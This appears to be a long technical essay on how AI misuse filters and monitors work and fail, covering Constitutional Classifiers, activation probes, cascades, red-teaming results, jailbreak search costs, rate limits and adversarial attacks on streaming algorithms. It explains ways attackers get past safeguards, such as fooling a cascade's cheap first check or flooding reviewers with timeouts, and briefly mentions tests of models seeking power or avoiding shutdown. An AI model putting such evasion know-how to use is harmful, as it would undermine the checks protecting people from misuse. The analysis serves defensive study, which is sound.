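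Human review may not be the safest fallback, because people approve too much. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session. If nobody is there to ask, the action does not run. A programmer's blog post, mejba.me's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, cites a study by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%.

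Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* also found fewer harmful actions in auto mode than with manual approval. The study covered real sessions from May and June 2026, but only those that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Another model graded the harm, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. Even so, the results suggest that asking a user to decide when a check doesn't finish can replace a good check with a much weaker one.

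An earlier flaw in Claude Code involved the same kind of fallback. IT Brief New Zealand's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (2026) reported in April that Claude Code checked only a fixed number of commands in a chain and then asked the user for approval instead of enforcing its bans. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw, according to VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains*.

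People are more likely to review well when they see few cases and have time to read them. A bank employee who looks at ten delayed payments a day is in a better position to do so than a programmer who clicks "allow" hundreds of times. An attacker who can cause many timeouts can remove that advantage by giving the reviewer too many cases to read carefully.

Isolation limits the damage when an unchecked action is harmful. A task can run in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and no access to the rest of the computer. Anthropic tells users to turn off Claude Code's permission checks only in isolated environments, such as containers without internet access. An isolated task can still ruin its own work, and it can leak data if it has a connection to the outside.

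An operator can also pause only the task whose check is late and let the others continue. This makes failing closed less disruptive, because one slow check no longer stops the whole service. It works only if the other tasks have their own share of the guard's computing capacity.

Whatever the fallback is, the system should raise an alarm for every item it did not check. Bro kept no record of the packets it had missed. Azure does mark each unfiltered answer, so the customer's application can count the marks and watch for a sudden rise, which would point to an outage or an attack. Claude Code handles one such case well. When a helper agent finishes a task, the classifier reviews everything it did, and if that review cannot take place, Claude Code passes on the result with a warning to treat it as untrusted. Its list of recently denied actions is less helpful, because it leaves out actions that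 Claude Code denied for lack of a verdict.

Counting timeouts is not enough against an attacker who needs only one unchecked answer, because one more timeout will not stand out. The operator can also store the unchecked items and run the filter on them once it is working again. This can identify an account that received a harmful answer in time to block its next request, although it cannot take back an answer that someone has already read.

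## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: average cost and rare failures

A filter is less likely to run out of time if it does little work on most requests. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has reduced the extra computing they need from about a quarter of what the model itself uses to about 1%. It has also published how often red-teamers, who try to break a system with its owner's permission, got past four versions of the classifiers.

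### Classifiers trained from written rules

The "constitution" is a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. The rules allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. As Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains, Claude uses the rules to write many sample requests and answers, both allowed and blocked, in several languages and styles. Anthropic trained one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. It also trained them on harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false alarms. If a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can change the rules, generate new samples and retrain.

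Anthropic tested the classifiers on 10,000 computer-generated attacks, and they cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. That increase is about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance.

The 4.4% is an average over a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic was more worried about a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets a model past its safeguards on most questions in a domain. In an earlier test, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours trying to jailbreak a prototype, and none found a strategy that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing to be practical.

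Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says the demonstration was easier to beat than a real product, because an automatic grader told people how well each attempt had gone and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

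### Judging the answer together with the request

In the 2025 system, one classifier read only the request and the other read only the answer. Red-teamers found attacks that exploited this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request, then checks the answer together with the request every few tokens as the model writes. This roughly halved the rate of serious failures in red-teaming but took 50% more computation.

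The attacks on the older system also made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions right, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. This gives some protection, because wrong answers are less useful to an attacker. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that other attacks might reduce accuracy less.

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues turned the exchange classifier into a cascade. A small screening classifier reads every exchange and sends about 10% to a main classifier roughly three times its size. The screening classifier can be overcautious because its false alarms lead to another check rather than a refusal. With newer underlying models and more efficient software, the cascade needed less than a fifth as much computation as the exchange classifier.

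### Reading the model's activations

The final version replaces the screening classifier with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations. These are the numbers that the model calculates at each layer for each token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

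The model has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe adds only this sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

The probe was harder to train than to run, because each training sample has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. A probe trained to rate every token of such an answer as harmful learns to rate ordinary openings as harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe rated as most harmful, so the harmless opening of a harmful exchange has little effect on training. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm, which matters because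 one alarm stops the whole answer. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger a block.

On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the probe missed 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tended to make different mistakes, and combining them worked better than using either alone. But because the attacks were recorded, they could not adapt to the probe.

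In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The system then combines the two results, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

### The most a cascade can cost

The compute a cascade uses depends on how much of the traffic goes on to the main classifier. In the version with two classifiers, suppose the screening classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the main classifier uses 3. With 10% of exchanges going on to the main classifier, the mean is 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 units per exchange. An exchange that goes through both uses 4 units. If an attacker could make every exchange go to the main classifier, the system would need about 3.1 times its usual compute.

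More generally, let *s* be the cost of screening, *m* the cost of the main classifier and *f* the share of traffic that it normally receives. The ratio of the highest cost to the mean is

(*s* + *m*) / (*s* + *fm*).

This ratio is never more than 1/*f*, however much computing the main classifier needs. When 10% of traffic goes on to the main classifier, the ratio cannot exceed 10. With the probe, screening takes almost no computing and 5.5% of traffic goes on, so the ratio is about 1/0.055, or 18. Reducing the computing needed for screening therefore increased the amplification factor from about 3 to about 18, although it reduced total computing.

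| System | Mean computing (2025 system = 100) | Computing if every exchange gets both checks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 150 | 1 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | about 86 | 3.1 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | about 64 | about 18 |

The averages come from Cunningham and colleagues, and the other figures follow from the shares of traffic given above. Even if every exchange got both checks, the cascade with the probe would need less computing than the 2025 system always needs.

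A cascade needs more computation to check a longer text, but the ratio between the computation for an attacker's text and for an ordinary text of the same length stays about the same. The operator can calculate this ratio before releasing the system. A backtracking pattern matcher has no such limit on the ratio, because each extra letter can double its work.

An operator still needs more capacity for the main classifier than the usual 5.5% of traffic requires, or a modest attack will overload it. Hostile requests that always go to the main classifier would double its work if they made up about 6% of all traffic. If the classifier is overloaded, the operator needs a rule for handling exchanges that are still waiting, as with any filter that cannot finish in time.

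The usual cost estimate leaves out this situation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study of probes by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, calculates the cost of a cascade from harmless requests alone, assuming that harmful ones are a negligible share of traffic. This method is reasonable for estimating a monthly bill, but it gives an average-case figure.

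They also warn that a cascade can miss an attack if the attacker gets the weak check to rate the request as harmless with high confidence, because the strong check then never runs on it. On their fixed test data, some cascades did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, because the weak check removed more false alarms than real attacks. They caution that this advantage may disappear when attackers target the weak check.

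During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software that ran the classifiers could let attacks through even if the classifiers were perfect. Two of the KeyTrap repairs had failed at first for a similar reason.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026, and recorded what it would have blocked. It flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those may have been harmful, so it would have refused at most 0.05% of harmless requests.

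Part of the large apparent improvement over the 2025 system's 0.38% may come from how Anthropic measured refusals. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the 2025 system refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% and the cascade of two classifiers 0.036%, both less than the final system, so the clearest gain from adding the probe is that it saves computation.

A low refusal rate is also easier to achieve for topics that rarely come up in ordinary use, such as nuclear weapons, than for security flaws, which many programmers ask about. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards also covered cybersecurity, and Anthropic reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not directly comparable with 0.05%, because one session can contain many requests, but it suggests a much higher rate of interruption.

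Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5 and sent them to a less capable model, so that users got some answer while Anthropic improved the classifier. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of requests sent to the less capable model by about 85%. Requests that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as those about virology, still go to that model.

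### Red-teaming as a measure of search cost

Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a serious failure of the classifiers if it got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. They compared the number of these failures with the number of requests red-teamers sent.

| System | Red-teaming requests | Serious failures | Requests per failure | 95% interval for requests per failure |
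|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | about 53,000 | 31,000 to 100,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 31,000 to 930,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | about 114,000 | 49,000 to 350,000 |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 36,000 to 7.8 million |

The last column comes from a standard calculation for rare events, which assumes that each request independently has the same small chance of causing a failure. For the cascade with the probe, a true rate of one failure in 36,000 requests would produce about 5.6 failures in 198,000 on average, and we would see one or none only 2.5% of the time. A true rate of one in 7.8 million would produce at least one failure 2.5% of the time. The data are consistent with any rate between these two, and the higher is more than 200 times the lower.

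So the table is only weak evidence that the final system is the most robust. If it failed as often as the separate classifiers, we would expect about 3.7 failures in 198,000 requests, and we would see one or no failures about 12% of the time. If it failed as often as the cascade of two classifiers, we would see one or no failures about half the time.

Red-teamers learn from each answer, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show. Conditions also changed between tests, and the four systems guarded three different Claude models. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced half the questions, raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000, and gave red-teamers practice questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made the later tests harder to pass, which counts in the cascades' favour.

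These figures are better read as the effort needed to find a failure than as a failure rate. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours in total on the final system, and the one who succeeded took 30 hours. An attacker starting from scratch can't know in advance whether the search will take 30 hours or fail. Against the separate classifiers, four strategies worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. The only such strategy against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Nobody in the reward programme found such a strategy against either cascade.

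Once someone has found a strategy that works, though, they can reuse it with almost no effort, as with Perl's colliding strings. A failure rate of one in 198,000 therefore does not mean that an attacker with a working strategy needs 198,000 requests for each answer.

The effort needed to find a jailbreak also depends on who is searching. The reward programme's 569,000 requests produced no jailbreak of the cascade of two classifiers that worked on all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. For a system that has to withstand well-funded attackers, the experts' success matters more than the rate in the table.

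Automated tools are also improving. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built an AI agent that attacks another model and adapts to its answers. They tested it on 100 harmful cybersecurity goals against Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The agent achieved half the goals with at most 30 requests per goal, while an older automated method needed up to 131. With up to 256 requests per goal, the agent achieved 84% of the goals and the older method 54%. Beam's defences and the goals tested differ from Anthropic's, so these results do not predict how the agent would do against Constitutional Classifiers.

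### Repairing a known failure

A developer can retrain a classifier quickly when someone reports a failure. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that an improved classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The repair took less than three weeks, but the new classifier flags more harmless programming requests.

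Anthropic judged this failure minor because several less capable models could find the same software flaws. It also considers complete protection "probably impossible" and expects people to find more failures. The 99% figure applies to the reported technique. The early KeyTrap patches were similarly limited, since they stopped the original attack but not the next one.

SC Media reported that, within a few hours, the UK government's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards on single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it had extended this to several steps of tool use, but it did not complete any long attack. The institute warned against using these times to measure robustness, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

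### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

A filter saves computing by doing less work than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can be a weakness. Its theorem is about filters that have too little time, whereas Amer and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, is about policies that no algorithm can decide, however long it runs.

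Ball and colleagues prove that for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from the innocent ones. The harmful prompts can make the model produce harmful outputs, and their source runs about as fast as the innocent source.

The proof needs several conditions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have good candidates, but nobody has proved that they are secure.
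- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter's designers can try out prompts on the model, but the filter cannot use the model's internal workings when it checks a request.
- The filter must let nearly all the innocent prompts through, since a filter could otherwise succeed by blocking everything.

The theorem shows only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof is contrived, but reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses turn into real ones. They give the example of a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum that stole over $60 million. This is a good reason for caution, but it is not evidence that Claude or Gemini has the weakness.

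Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside a model can make it safe. Their conclusion is broader than the theorem, which leaves several options open. A filter as powerful as the model might work, though they ask how anyone would make sure the filter itself was safe, and why they would still need the original model. Developers can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, or build a safeguard that reads its activations.

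Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on checking outputs. For any model, there is a similar one whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's outputs, even if the filter runs longer than the model. This limit matters only when harm is hard to recognise because, as Ball and colleagues point out, an output filter is simple to build when it can easily tell whether an answer is harmful.

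The theorem about prompts doesn't apply to Anthropic's final system, because its probe reads activations and both its checks read the answer as well as the request. The system could still fail, since a probe does far less computation than the model and may miss some of what the activations contain.

### Google's probes

Google DeepMind has deployed probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the cascade, which works differently from Anthropic's. The probe alone clears requests with very low scores and blocks those with very high scores. It sends only the uncertain ones to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

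On test data, a cascade of this kind made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and could do so while using Flash for less than 10% of requests. If an attacker sent only requests that the probe was unsure about, each would cost around 50 times the average. That ratio is higher than for Anthropic's system but is still limited, because no request costs more than one run of the probe and one of Flash.

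The probes worked poorly on long texts. Google had trained them mostly on short prompts, and a few harmful lines in a long document changed the average score very little. Training on long documents would have cost more than ten times as much, so the researchers instead made the probe use the highest score for any token rather than the average. Harmless text around a harmful passage no longer hides it.

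This helped with long documents, but the new probes did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than text filters, because it is harder to manipulate a model's internal state than its output. Google's result suggests that this advantage may be small once attackers adapt, at least for probes that read only the request.

### Newer probes and self-assessment

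Alfano and colleagues published Reflection AI's probe in November 2026. It keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each score depends on earlier messages as well as the current token. The team trained it on more than a million labelled passages, marking the harmful parts of each session instead of giving the whole session one label. The probe can therefore learn to raise its score for a harmful request and lower it again if the model refuses.

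The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in the test, while Kimi K3, a separate language model that read the text, detected 72.7%. Alfano and colleagues had configured both to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless sessions. Blocking one in 20 ordinary sessions would annoy many users, but the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower because the researchers had chosen difficult harmless sessions.

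With 64 users at once, running the probe reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6%, but it required an additional graphics processor. Alfano and colleagues also replayed a set of attacks on Beam that had succeeded 8.27% of the time. If every attack the probe flagged counts as blocked, the success rate falls to 0.56%. The attackers had adapted to Beam but not to the probe, so this result doesn't establish whether the probe does better than Google's against attackers trying to beat it.

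Anthropic has also begun to use the full model as a monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude, after each response, whether the conversation was potentially harmful. This takes little compute because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a short assessment. On Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

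Self-assessment avoids one condition of Ball and colleagues' theorem, because the model doing the checking is as capable as the model it checks. But a strategy that misleads Claude during a conversation might also mislead it when it assesses that conversation. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it does not count misuse that both missed. Since June, however, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, though only after Claude had responded.

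## Rate limits: how many tries an attacker gets and what each one reveals

Red-teamers sent 198,000 requests to the final version of Anthropic's classifiers and found one serious failure. With a rate limit of 100 requests a day per account, an outsider would need nearly five and a half years to send that many from one account, but only about two days from a thousand accounts.

### Floods, prepared inputs and live searches

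A rate limit restricts attackers who need many requests to flood a service. But, as with KeyTrap and sponge examples, capping the number of requests does not cap the work they cause. Ten requests a minute use a tenth of a second of processor time if each takes 10 milliseconds, but 100 seconds if each takes 10 seconds, which is more than one core can supply in a minute. The operator therefore also has to limit each user's total computing time or tokens.

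A rate limit does almost nothing against an attacker who has already prepared a bad input. Crosby and Wallach found strings that collide in Perl's hash tables on their own computer, where no server could slow them down. Anyone with a copy of the filter they want to beat can likewise test inputs on it privately as often as they like, then send a single request.

Rate limits help most against an attacker who has no copy of the system and must search for a working attack by querying the live one. The provider then controls both how many tries the attacker gets and what each one reveals.

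### The chance of at least one success

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table uses *p* = 1/198,000, the rate from the red-teaming test. That rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single failure.

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
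|---|---|
| 1,980 | 1% |
| 19,800 | 9.5% |
| 137,000 | 50% |
| 198,000 | 63% |
| 594,000 | 95% |

When *n* is small, the attacker's chance of success is close to *n* × *p*, so halving the number of tries roughly halves the chance. Halving has less effect when the attacker has many tries. For example, cutting 594,000 tries in half only lowers the chance from 95% to 78%.

Learning from the replies can make a search much shorter than the formula suggests. Suppose someone has to guess a whole number between 1 and a million, with a limit of 100 guesses a day. If they learn only whether each guess is right, they will need about 500,000 guesses on average, which would take almost 14 years. If they also learn whether a wrong guess is too high or too low, they will need at most 20 guesses, so the limit won't delay them.

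Tries are also correlated. A filter with no randomness always returns the same result for the same text, so repeating a blocked request is pointless, and similar requests tend to fail together. Suppose half of all attackers have an approach that works once in 99,000 tries, and the other half have one that never works. The average success rate per try is still one in 198,000, but after 198,000 tries only 43% of attackers will have succeeded, compared with 63% in the table. In this case the formula overstates the attacker's chance of success, though ignoring what attackers learn usually has the opposite effect.

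The formula also leaves out what happens after the first success, when an attacker can often reuse a working strategy until the developer finds out and blocks it. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, adds a countermeasure and tests again.

### Bloom filters and secret keys

Theorists have studied what attackers can learn from a system's replies, mostly for programs much simpler than AI filters. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, give the example of an internet provider whose monitoring program flags suspicious traffic. When the provider slows down the addresses involved, the attackers notice and spread their traffic more thinly. The usual proofs that such a program is accurate assume that its input does not depend on its random choices, which is no longer true once attackers can react to its output.

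*Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) analyses a program that, like many content filters, answers only yes or no. A Bloom filter stores a set of items in much less memory than a full list. It always answers yes for items in the set, but it also wrongly answers yes for a small share of other items. Storing a million email addresses with an error rate of one in 1,000 takes at least about 10 million bits, or about 1.2 MB.

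One of their examples is a mail service that uses a Bloom filter to recognise approved senders. A spammer can send messages to their own account and see which ones arrive. Each test uses up a new sender address, but after a short series of tests the spammer may be able to predict many more addresses that the filter would wrongly accept.

Naor and Yogev define security through a game. The attacker chooses the set, asks about up to *t* items one at a time, sees each answer, and then names an item they have not asked about. The filter is resilient if the chance of a wrong yes for that item is still at most ε, whatever method the attacker used. Against such a filter, the attacker gains no advantage by learning from the answers, but can still find mistakes by luck, at about the rate the simple formula predicts. *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025) credits Naor and his co-authors with the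 first major model of attacks on Bloom filters.

Their first result is that a compact Bloom filter can withstand any feasible number of queries from an attacker with realistic computing power only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and cryptographers have good candidates but no proof that any exist. If there were none, an attacker could use the filter's answers to build an imitation of it, then search the imitation for mistakes. A rate limit could slow the first stage but not the second, which would take place on the attacker's own computer. Randomizing the answers, or changing the filter's memory after each query, would not remove the need for one-way functions.

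This attack may require a very large number of answers. For a filter whose memory stays fixed, the number is at most proportional to the memory in bits divided by the lowest error rate possible with that memory. In the email example, this limit is around 10 billion, ignoring a constant factor. A weakly designed filter could fail after far fewer answers.

If suitable one-way functions exist, a secret key is enough to protect the filter. The filter scrambles every item with the key before looking it up, so an attacker's chosen items behave like random ones. Only the key takes extra memory. Naor and Yogev's version uses the encryption instructions built into modern processors and runs about as fast as an ordinary Bloom filter.

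A key of this kind does not stop an attacker with unlimited computing power. Against such an attacker, Naor and Yogev built a filter that withstands *t* queries using memory proportional to *n* log(1/ε) + *t*, where *n* is the number of stored items. The designer has to choose *t* in advance, and each additional query requires a little more memory. A cap on total queries would set *t*, which a daily limit with no end date would not do.

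An AI classifier cannot copy the scrambling method, because scrambling destroys any similarity between items and a classifier has to recognise new harmful requests by their similarity to known ones. This loss doesn't matter to a Bloom filter, which looks only for exact matches.

### Linear sketches

For some programs, keeping the random choices secret does not help for long. A program that monitors a large network often can't keep a separate count for every address, so it keeps a sketch, a much shorter list of numbers from which it estimates facts about the full data. In a linear sketch, each number is a weighted sum of all the counts, usually with random weights.

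The sum of the squared packet counts per address shows how concentrated the traffic is. A hundred packets give 10 × 10², or 1,000, if they are spread evenly over ten addresses, and 10,000 if they all come from one. The AMS sketch, by Alon, Matias and Szegedy, estimates this sum by giving each address a random weight of +1 or −1, adding up the weighted counts and squaring the total. For counts of 3 and 4, the total is equally likely to be 7 or 1, ignoring its sign. The squares are 49 and 1, and their average is 25, which equals 3² + 4². A program keeps many such totals with different weights and averages their squares to reduce the error.

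Because there are fewer sums than counts, some changes to the data leave every sum the same. In a sketch with a single sum, if one address has weight +1 and another has −1, adding 1,000 packets to each leaves the sum unchanged. Someone who knew all the weights could make very large changes that the program would not detect.

Hardt and Woodruff prove in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (2012) that an attacker can learn enough about the weights from the program's answers alone, even if each answer is a single bit indicating whether the data is "small" or "large". Their method works against every linear sketch, unless the sketch has nearly as many sums as there are counts and so saves almost no memory. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of sums. The attack works even if the program has unlimited computing power to work out its answers. Cryptography does not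 prevent the attack either, because the attacker needs only a feasible amount of computing.

The attacker sends the queries in rounds and adjusts them only between rounds. The number of rounds is at most the number of sums, and Hardt and Woodruff show that this is close to the minimum. With far fewer rounds, some sketches would survive any polynomial number of queries. An attacker's success therefore depends on how often they can react to results, as well as how many requests they can send.

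A polynomial number of queries can still be impractically large, but later researchers found attacks on particular sketches that need far fewer. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that breaks a popular sketch for finding the largest counts, using about as many queries as the sketch has numbers. It also presents a version that withstands about the square of that many queries. For a sketch of 1,000 numbers, this raises the limit from roughly a thousand queries to roughly a million, ignoring constant factors.

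### Answers that rarely change

Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms*, showed that the AMS sketch fails even when an attacker can only add data. With a number of additions proportional to the number of sums the sketch keeps, the attacker has a 99% chance of pushing the estimate off by more than half. But they also found general ways to protect streaming algorithms when the data only grows.

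Their main method limits how much the answers reveal. The program publishes a rounded estimate and changes it only when the true value has moved by a set factor. If that factor is two, a value that rises from 1 to a billion changes the published figure only about 30 times, however many updates arrive. The program keeps a separate copy of the sketch for each change, each with its own random weights, and switches to the next copy when the published figure changes. An attacker may see a billion answers, but nearly all of them repeat the previous one, and each change reveals something only about a copy that the program will not use again.

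This works against attackers with unlimited computing power. The memory it needs depends on how many times the answer can change, which Ben-Eliezer and colleagues call the flip number, and much less on the total number of answers. For counting distinct items, they also give a version that relies on cryptography and needs almost no extra memory, but it protects only against attackers with limited computing power.

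Later researchers reduced the number of copies needed by combining the copies' answers so that the result reveals little about any single copy. According to *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025), a program using this approach needs about √*t* copies to answer *t* adaptive queries, or around 100 copies for 10,000 queries.

If attackers can also remove data, they can make the value rise and fall as often as they like, so the flip number may be huge. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) disproved a conjecture that a secure program would then need memory proportional to the number of different items, which is no better than keeping a full list of counts. A linear sketch makes all its random choices at the start, which gives an attacker time to work them out. The paper's method starts new sketches, with new random choices, while the data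 is still arriving. Its memory for estimating the sum of squares grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of items. A server that picks a new hash seed at each restart similarly limits the damage from a leaked seed.

The rounding method doesn't transfer directly to a content filter, because the filter has to judge each new request separately. A program that reports a count can repeat its last answer most of the time, since the count changes gradually.

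### Forecasting rare behaviour

Even without adaptive attackers, a provider has to estimate what a model will do over far more requests than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to do this from a small sample. A model's answers vary, so a request that fails once may succeed if someone sends it again. They call the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour the request's elicitation probability. If *n* requests have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is

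1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

This is the earlier formula with a different probability for each request. Most of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a small test will probably miss the worst of them.

The researchers found that these highest values grow in a regular way. If we plot −log(−log *p*) for the worst request in *n* against log *n*, the points for large *n* lie close to a straight line. For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and on a straight line it halves again with every tenfold increase in *n*. The worst request in 10,000 should have a probability of 10⁻², or 1%, and the worst in 100,000 should have 10%. A test of 1,000 requests would probably have shown no bad answer.

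In their main tests, a model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest values in samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and forecast the results for much larger sets. For comparison, they fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to the whole sample. The table converts the average forecast errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

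| What they forecast | Typical error, straight line | Typical error, bell-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of requests above a set probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer (from 1,000 requests) | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

A forecast that is off by a factor of 50 can still be useful here, because the researchers usually measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, and many of those probabilities were tiny. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The straight-line method was also less likely to give false reassurance, since it underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the curve.

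In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers repeatedly and counted those that contained a key piece of information about the substance. The error in the highest probability was typically a factor of only about 1.5. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, with an average error of 5 percentage points. However, a model may behave differently when it is not choosing from a list.

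Jones and colleagues forecast at most a thousand times beyond their sample, while a popular model receives billions of requests. They expect the trend to continue but have not tested it at that scale. They also assume that later requests come from the same source as the sample, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. Such a forecast can help a provider judge the risk from a known type of request at a given volume, but it does not cover new requests that an attacker writes after studying earlier refusals.

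### Accounts, bans and trusted users

A per-account limit is only as strong as the barrier to opening another account. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) lists detecting and banning malicious users among the safeguards that companies may add to refusals and filters. Suppose a provider closes an account after 20 blocked requests. If nearly all of an attacker's 198,000 tries are blocked, the attacker needs about 9,900 accounts. If the provider can also link accounts, for example through a shared payment card, and closes them in groups of 50, the attacker needs 198 separate identities.

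The provider also has to avoid banning innocent people. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, someone who sends 100 a day will have one blocked about every 20 days and reach 20 blocks after 400 days. Counting only the past week's blocks would protect that user, but not a virologist whose harmless questions may set off the same filter several times a day. False alarms are correlated too, which is a good reason for a person to review an account before closing it.

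Some providers also vary what a model will do depending on the user. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive cybersecurity and biology abilities of its GPT-5.6 models for "trusted defenders". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. This arrangement lets a provider be strict with strangers and still help trusted professionals. But trusted accounts become more valuable to steal or misuse, so the provider still needs to monitor them.

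Providers can also search for failures themselves, without any rate limit. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or about 80 years on a single one, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. An outsider limited to ordinary accounts would find it hard to match that amount of searching, though the number of hours does not measure how good the search was.

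### Hours of expert effort

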